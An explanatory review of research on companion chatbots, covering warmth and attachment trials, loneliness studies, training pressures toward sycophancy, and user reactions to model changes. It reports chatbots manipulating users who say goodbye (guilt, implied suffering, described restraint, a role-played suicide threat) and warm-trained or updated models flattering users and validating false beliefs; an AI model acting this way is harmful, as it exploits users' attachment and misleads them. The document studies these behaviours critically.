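Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. Some of the 44% were probably being polite, as people often are to computers. In the single-session trial, 28% said goodbye, which gives a rough idea of how many did so out of politeness. The other 16 percentage points may reflect a bond that grew over the month, though people who sign up for a month of conversations may also be keener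 on chatbots to begin with.

The test gives less support to the idea that warmth creates the bond. Users said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest one, and overall warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. Kirk and colleagues suspect that users of the coldest version were curious about how it would handle a farewell. Nearly 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a cold farewell could also have hurt users who were fond of the chatbot.

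### The number needed to harm

The researchers also examined whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 44.8% of people and both fell in 19.1%. Another 12.7% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.4% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of "dependency formation".

They then calculated a number needed to harm, which in medicine is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.32 for this pattern, meaning that the odds of showing it were 1.32 times as high with a warm chatbot as with a cold one. (The odds are the share of people who show the pattern divided by the share who don't.) A share of about 21% among users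 of the cold versions fits their results. That figure is back-calculated, not one they report, but it allows the steps to be followed:

- odds with a cold chatbot: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266
- odds with a warm chatbot: 0.266 × 1.32 = 0.351
- share with a warm chatbot: 0.351 / 1.351 = 26%
- number needed to harm: 1 / (0.26 − 0.21) = 20

If 20 people used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for a month, about one more of them would show the pattern. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. An odds ratio of 1.28 would give a share of about 25% and a number needed to harm of 23. The reported number needed to harm is 28 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 12 for a warm chatbot and emotional topics together compared with a cold chatbot and political topics.

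"Harm" is too strong a word for a rise in wanting combined with a fall in liking. The classification depends only on direction, so it would include a person whose sadness rose by two points and whose enjoyment fell by one, even if she slept well and never thought about the chatbot at weekends. The 23.4% also don't look like a distinct group of people. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 42.5%, so about 29% would have shown both changes by chance if the two had been unrelated. The actual figure was lower because liking and wanting still tended to move together. The calculation does show that warmth made this unwelcome combination somewhat more common.

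### Mood and health

People felt slightly better after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one (2.9 points on a 100-point scale), but that advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. The emotional health score combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and the social health score combined those on loneliness and contact with others. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.05 in social health, and neither difference was significant. The margins of error were narrow enough to make even a small benefit or harm (conventionally 0.2 standard deviations) very unlikely over four weeks.

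Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that flattery made no difference to people's emotional wellbeing after three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a companion relieved loneliness each time people used it during a week, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

The topic of conversation did affect emotional health. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters scored 0.09 standard deviations lower than those who had debated policy. To find out which group had changed, Kirk and colleagues compared both with people in the single-session trial, who had used the chatbot once. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-session group, and the personal group had about the same. The researchers conclude that emotional conversations probably do no direct harm but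 may take up time that people could spend on something better.

That interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on the comparison that was not randomised. If the people in the month-long trial were already likely to improve for other reasons, the policy debates may have had no effect and the emotional conversations may have slightly reduced the improvement. The effect is tiny either way.

### Applying the results to real chatbots

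The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far less capable than the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. Many commercial companions also have a name, a face and a voice, and their users choose when to talk, what to talk about and for how long. These differences could make attachment to commercial chatbots stronger than any seen in the trial. Everyone in the trial followed the same schedule, so the trial did not test the effects of heavier use.

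However, the comparison between warm and cold versions probably overstates the effect of an ordinary design decision. Few companies would sell a companion as cold as λ = −1. They more often choose between a model's normal manner and a somewhat warmer one, and that change should have an effect smaller than six points. The trial also doesn't settle whether warmth makes people easier to influence, because the researchers are publishing the results of its weekly persuasion tasks separately.

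### Why training can favour warmth

The ratings developers use to train chatbots come mostly from brief conversations, so developers who relied on them would overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run. Users rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, nearly three times the gap in the twentieth. Collecting ratings after a month would reduce the error, but warm versions would still score higher, and the ratings would not measure separation distress.

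Training can also magnify a slight preference. Developers often use people's choices between pairs of replies to give each reply a score. In the usual method,

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two replies 55% of the time. Its score is then higher than the other's by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, ideal training would make the odds of the warmer one e^(0.20/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, a typical value, that is about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the warmer reply 88% of the time. Real training is messier, but it also tends to make replies that raters narrowly prefer much more common.

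*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' wellbeing, adds that companies reinforce this pressure when they judge their products by retention and satisfaction, since they seldom measure how users fare in the long term.

How strongly raters favour flattery is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, the reply that people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the collection from the website Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In the third, which recruited raters in five countries to capture varied values, they were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was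 appropriate.

These results weaken the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter by rewarding flattery, but they varied widely. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So it matters which raters a developer chooses and what it asks them. Moreover, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement, and a reply can be warm without agreeing, as when a friend kindly tells the driver that he drinks too much.

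OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later, and listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

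Developers who only want to make a chatbot friendlier can also make it more flattering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer replies, which raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The problem was worst when users expressed vulnerability. In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that the warmer models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

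Chatbots became warmer while this kind of training was spreading. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama steered to λ = 0.27, which is more than halfway from Llama's normal manner to the version that produced the most attachment. Training on ratings may have caused the rise, or companies may have made their models friendlier on purpose, and the test can't distinguish the two.

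Letting users choose would not necessarily reverse the trend. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. Participants had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, so these choices too were based on first impressions.

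## Loneliness, heavy use and individual differences

Loneliness is an unwelcome gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want, so being alone doesn't always make someone lonely, and married people can be lonely too. A chatbot might narrow the gap by providing company, or widen it by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with friends. Lonely people may also be more likely to start using chatbots, in which case users would be lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. More than one of these can be true of the same person, who could be lonely before using a chatbot, feel better for an hour after each conversation, and see less of their family over the following months.

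### Relief after a conversation

Short experiments give the clearest evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a session with a companion chatbot. Other participants did nothing, watched YouTube videos, talked to another person, or talked to the chatbot believing it was human. The companion reduced loneliness more than the videos did, and about as much as a conversation with a person. People had underestimated how much the companion would help.

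To investigate why companion chatbots relieve loneliness, researchers in another experiment compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler program that could do only basic tasks. How heard people felt explained more of the relief from loneliness than how competently the chatbot kept up the conversation. This finding is correlational because researchers could only assign people a chatbot, not control whether they felt heard.

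De Freitas and colleagues began the research after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app relieved loneliness, but they registered their plans for the experiments in advance and published the data. Asking participants about loneliness both before and after a conversation may also hint at the answer researchers hope for, but a final experiment asked only afterward and again found a benefit.

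These experiments measured how people felt within minutes. In the team's week-long study, the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which took a few seconds a day.

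A chatbot and a person may therefore be equally good company for fifteen minutes but differ over two weeks, because a fellow student can suggest lunch. Nicholas Epley, one of the psychologists behind the 2007 theory of anthropomorphism, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection. But new students are surrounded by people who also need friends. A housebound widower is not, and for him the fairer comparison may be between a chatbot and little or no company. Even for people like him, the longer trials are discouraging. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were as lonely after three weeks of Replika as after three weeks of word games, and in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, a warm chatbot benefited social health no more than a cold one.

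One objection to these trials is that researchers gave chatbots to people who may not have wanted them. Experiments by Shi and colleagues, which gave people an AI or a human listener regardless of which they had asked for, support this objection. People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as a human listener on both measures. An automated check found the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference probably came from the users. Trials that assign chatbots at random may therefore underestimate what willing users get from them, though a good rating for a five-minute chat doesn't show that a chatbot makes people less lonely over a month.

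### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial, in which personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to take personal matters to an AI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. They were randomly assigned a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice), making nine groups of about 109 people.

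The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four, although the conversations differed between groups. The shift in preferences towards AI therefore came without a detectable difference in loneliness. News coverage in spring 2025 relied on the March 2025 version of the paper, which the current version replaces.

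The trial can't show that using ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, because all nine groups used it. It could also have missed small differences between the groups. With about 327 people using each way of communicating, it could fairly reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but not a tenth.

Participants who used the chatbot for longer than the required five minutes a day had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This finding is correlational, because Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk.

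Heavy users could be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Suppose that in a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 200 have a bad month, perhaps because they lose a job or fall out with a friend. Their loneliness averages 6 out of 10, and half of them use the chatbot heavily. The other 800 average 3, and one in eight uses it heavily. The 200 heavy users, 100 from each group, then average 4.5, while the 800 light users average about 3.4. The heavy users are more than a point lonelier because bad months lead to both loneliness and heavy use.

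Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for a bad month that came afterwards. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes, and get them to keep to those amounts.

### Two weeks without AI

A more practical experiment takes AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

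Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in people who went without AI for two weeks than in those who did so for one day. The two-week group also had more in-person contact (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. These effects are all small, and the researchers found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing.

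Companionship can't explain much of this, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help that used to bring people together. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues, but only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI.

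People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from the break than people who spent less, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. Daily minutes may be a poor measure of how large a part AI plays in someone's life.

Participants knew what they were giving up, and those who completed two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for one day. Some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers expected. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), so the people left in each group may have differed. Because everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, the study probably excluded the people most dependent on it.

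### A year of surveys

Experiments rarely last longer than a month. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year, four months apart. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, between 26% and 30% of participants at each survey had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

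Repeated surveys let researchers separate two questions that a single survey mixes up. One is whether people who use chatbots more are lonelier than people who use them less, which is a between-person difference. The other is whether the same person becomes lonelier after using a chatbot more than before, which is a within-person effect. In this invented example, the two have opposite answers:

| | Days of use a week, at three surveys | Loneliness from 0 to 10, at the same surveys | Average use | Average loneliness |
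|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 day | 3 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6 | 5 days | 7 |

Ben and Ana are each one point less lonely for every extra day a week they use the chatbot. Ben uses it four days a week more than Ana but is four points lonelier, so a comparison between them makes chatbots look harmful. Perhaps Ben is shy, which makes him both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. Comparing Ben with himself over time removes the influence of shyness, because he is equally shy at every survey. It can't remove the influence of things that change between surveys, such as a divorce.

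Folk and Dunn's main finding is that people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to report more emotional isolation at the next survey, and people who felt more isolated tended to increase their use. The two could reinforce each other, but the evidence for this rests on a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. When the researchers used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

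A single question may detect a real change in isolation that a broad measure obscures, or it may mostly reflect how someone felt that week. Either way, the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because the first finding held up on both measures. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

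They also asked about upheavals such as moving house or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people tended to feel less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. Breakups therefore don't seem to explain the association. The bus driver turned to a chatbot when his wife left, so he may not be typical.

### Disclosure and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a chatbot made for companionship and role-play, and 237 of them also donated their conversations. The study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its wellbeing score combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging.

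11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship. People who used chatbots more for companionship had lower wellbeing, whether the researchers identified this use from people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their conversations.

More intense use, however, was associated with higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with a scale adapted from one for Facebook, not by counting hours. People scored higher if they felt proud of using the chatbots or had made them part of their daily routine, and someone who enjoys a hobby would score high on a similar scale. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the MIT and OpenAI trial. In the donated conversations, the association with higher wellbeing disappeared.

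The most widely reported finding concerns self-disclosure. Zhang and colleagues tested whether intensity and disclosure had the same association with wellbeing in people who came mainly for companionship as in everyone else. Adding up the coefficients in their models gives these results, where a positive number means that more of the behaviour went with higher wellbeing:

| | Main purpose was something else | Main purpose was companionship |
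|---|---|---|
| More intense use | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| More self-disclosure | +0.08 | −0.30 |

Among people who used chatbots for companionship, those who disclosed more had lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in friends usually goes with higher wellbeing. In its account of the research, Stanford (2026) suggests one reason may be that chatbots can't share personal information in return as people do.

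A simpler explanation is that unhappy people have more troubles to disclose. Among the highly disclosing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Someone with suicidal thoughts would have low wellbeing whether or not they mentioned them to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low wellbeing may lead to disclosure. The result also depends on only the 133 or so people who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions instead, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

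The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because researchers who survey people only once can't tell whether loneliness got worse.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More intense chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing at follow-up, but it did predict more companionship use and self-disclosure, so casual users can develop closer relationships with chatbots over time. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI by then.

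People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as displacement, with chatbots taking the place of human company. The estimated effect on wellbeing is tiny, at about −0.02 standard deviations. This is the product of the link from intensity of engagement to time with others (−0.17) and the link from time with others to wellbeing (about 0.14). The researchers also measured time with others and current chatbot use in the same survey, so the influence could run the other way. For example, a woman whose friends had moved away that year might have turned to a chatbot because she had fewer people to see.

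### Who may gain and who is at risk

In the first Character.AI study, people with few close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and disclosed more to them. Companionship use looked neither better nor worse for these people than for the well connected, and a further test indicated that any difference was very small. A difference should have appeared if chatbots made up for missing friends or were especially bad for people who lacked them.

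People with small networks had lower wellbeing overall, but the paper's figures suggest that more intense use among them went with higher wellbeing. The association was about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, compared with 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Stanford's account says instead that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor wellbeing.

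*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a more encouraging result from a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale, usually scored from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 among those with many.

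Selection might explain why users were less lonely than non-users, because cheerful, curious older people may be the first to try new technology and the volunteers were not a representative sample. The result can't be explained by lonely people being more likely to take up chatbots, since that would have made users lonelier than non-users. Among the users, each extra point on a measure of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even at the same frequency of use. An older woman who enjoys a daily chat with an AI may be less lonely than her neighbours, while one who becomes upset when the service is down may be lonelier than other users.

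The evidence on teenagers is weaker. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. Some posters found comfort in a companion chatbot, explored their identity or rehearsed difficult conversations. Others described dependence, trouble at school and chatbots replacing friends. Some felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

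The researchers searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, so the collection can't show how common these problems are. A language model estimated the posters' ages from clues such as references to teachers and exams, and nobody verified its estimates. Part of the concern about teenagers is that they are still learning to handle disagreement and make up after a quarrel, and an agreeable chatbot gives them little practice. This argument is plausible, but a collection of posts can't test it.

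Personality and circumstances don't always predict companionship use as one might expect. In Zhang and colleagues' first study, single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main purpose, while non-binary people were more likely to. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more and found it more socially attractive were more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use. Their trust may have led to dependence, or depending on ChatGPT may have given them a reason to think well of it.

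Some researchers now look for types of user instead of studying one trait at a time. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. They found five profiles among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, ranging from people who treated it mainly as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Three-quarters of the participants named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Participants who found their AI more useful also tended to feel closer to it, and people could feel very close to an AI without believing that it had a mind.

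People in the closer profiles reported a stronger sense of care and belonging, which is unsurprising because Sahandi and Banks used closeness to the AI to form the profiles. But the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness. Someone can feel cared for by a chatbot and still have nobody to call for practical help.

Sahandi and Banks also list earlier attempts to sort users into types. In one, Liu and colleagues divided companion users into seven groups based on their habits, loneliness and problematic use, and named two of the groups "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely light". If both types are common, a study that averages over all users could find almost no association between use and loneliness, even though some people depend heavily on a chatbot and others are very lonely.

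## Leaving or losing a companion chatbot

Someone who can open a chatbot at any hour has few chances to find out how much they rely on it. They learn more when contact is about to end, because they decide to leave or the company changes or withdraws the chatbot.

### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a person. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that 11% to 20% did so, depending on the data, and that on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, so a company that earns money from engagement may be tempted to use the chatbot's reply to keep them.

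*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of six apps. De Freitas and two colleagues held 200 short conversations on each, using new accounts or fresh chats, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after the chatbot's fourth reply. Two people then checked the 1,200 answers for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the answers from Flourish, an app built for wellbeing.

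The study's overall rate of 37.4% averages the first five apps and leaves out Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. An earlier version of the study, by De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp, gave 43%. These rates are the percentage of goodbyes that got a manipulative reply, and most conversations end without a goodbye. If 11% to 20% of conversations include one, users would get a manipulative reply in about 4% to 7% of all conversations.

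The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments, whose plans they had registered in advance. (The paper's four numbered studies are the audit and three experiments.)

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
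| Implying that the chatbot will suffer | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
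| None (plain farewell) | | | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of the five manipulative lines, chosen at random. All five kept people talking for longer. The hint that they would miss something had the largest effect, the "up to 14-fold" rise that Harvard Gazette reports. It added about three messages and 82 seconds. The multiple is large because people who received a plain farewell sent hardly any further messages.

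Participants also had not chosen to leave. The researchers told them their required time was over and instructed them to say goodbye. Someone with a pressing reason to leave, such as an early shift the next morning, might have been harder to keep in the conversation.

Curiosity best explained why people stayed after the hint, since "one more thing" makes people want to know what it is. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic but none of the extra time, so angry people probably sent a quick retort and left. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages or the extra time. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it, like the person who told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

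In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. These lines therefore work even on users who aren't attached, so someone who lingers after one is not necessarily reliant on the chatbot.

A company can lose customers by using these tactics. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and said how they would react. Lines that implied suffering or restraint made them much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although it had kept people talking the longest. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, so De Freitas's data seem to differ slightly from his statement in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are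 not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Participants did not hold the hint against the company, but they were judging an app they had never used, and a regular user who gets the same hint every night may lose patience with it.

### Companions that ask for care

Guilt explained none of the extra messages to Jessie, but people seldom feel much guilt towards someone they met 15 minutes ago. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

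These people often felt responsible for their companion. One woman told hers every morning that she loved him, and the chatbot kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him. She came to believe that an AI companion may be "the one who needs companionship more". A man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what had worried it. Another woman decided to delete her companion after an exam, when she no longer needed its support, but its reply to her farewell made her doubt the decision.

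Some of the behaviour is harder to classify. The same woman's companion had encouraged her to go out and talk to people, and added that she would always have it until then, much as a kind friend might.

The study shows that users can take such pleas seriously, but it can't show how common the pleas are, because it had 16 participants, a few of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships. Some Replika users in earlier interviews also felt responsible for the chatbot, so this reaction is unlikely to be limited to one app.

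### Where the pleading comes from

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship to get them to act in ways that benefit the product. But their interviews and chat excerpts show only what the chatbots wrote, and a pleading line could have at least three causes.

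A companion chatbot may plead with a user to stay because its deployer told it to in the system prompt or trained it to prolong conversations. The model may also have learned this from human writing, which includes many novels and messages in which lovers beg each other to stay. Or it may be playing a part that a user wrote.

In the study's most alarming case, a companion told a woman who wanted to break up with it that it would kill itself if she left. This was probably role-play, since another user had created the character from a mentally ill man in a book the woman didn't know well. The company didn't write the threat, but it let a chatbot make it to someone who found it frightening.

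The man who was tired of studying was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI had no obvious reason to instruct it to express worry about being abandoned. More likely, the model was continuing the romance he had begun, in the way such scenes usually go.

Role-play by users can't explain Replika's 31% in the audit, because the researchers set up new profiles and had exchanged only a few messages with each. The company's instructions or the model's training must be responsible. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, so the differences between these apps may partly reflect which characters their users like. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that a company can avoid them, but not that the other five companies wrote theirs on purpose.

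One participant's case looks more like deliberate design. Her AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The company designed the message limit, but it is unclear whether it also designed the quarrels.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could send the same goodbyes to one model with and without the company's system prompt. If the pleading stopped when the prompt was removed, the prompt was causing it. They could also keep the prompt and change only the character, from jealous to easy-going, to measure the effect of role-play. Comparing the model before and after the company's training would show what that training added. Outsiders can usually run only the role-play test, because the others require access to the company's systems.

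A company might never have asked for clingy replies but left them in after noticing that they kept people on the app. Only its internal records, such as the results of tests comparing two versions, could show whether this happened.

### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

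For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. The total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts in each period. To check the automatic labels, the researchers read 100 posts classified as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

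Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321 and outnumbered posts about mental health by five to one. A lifetime subscription cost $299.99, and anyone who had bought one partly for this feature had reason to be angry, even if they weren't attached to the chatbot. The same post can also contain both grief and an ordinary customer complaint.

In a separate survey, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a scale of 0 to 100, they expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as their favourite app or car, but to mourn it more. The difference suggests that users see Replika as more than a product they like. However, these were predictions, and Replika's chief executive had helped get the survey posted in the company's own online communities,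 where its keenest users gather.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn it much more (51 out of 100) than those who imagined it staying the same (8). The option to go back to the old version lowered the score for a cold companion to 39.

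Improvements to a companion can also hurt users. Another 302 users imagined either no change, a companion that understood language better, or one that had become able to love hundreds of other users at once. Their mourning scores averaged 14, 21 and 40, respectively. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable, so a company that checks only whether a new model performs better could miss the harm.

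### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o had a reputation for warmth, and many people treated it as a companion. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers.

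In September 2025, Nick Turley of OpenAI said that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics", as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations. Protests resumed in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o that February.

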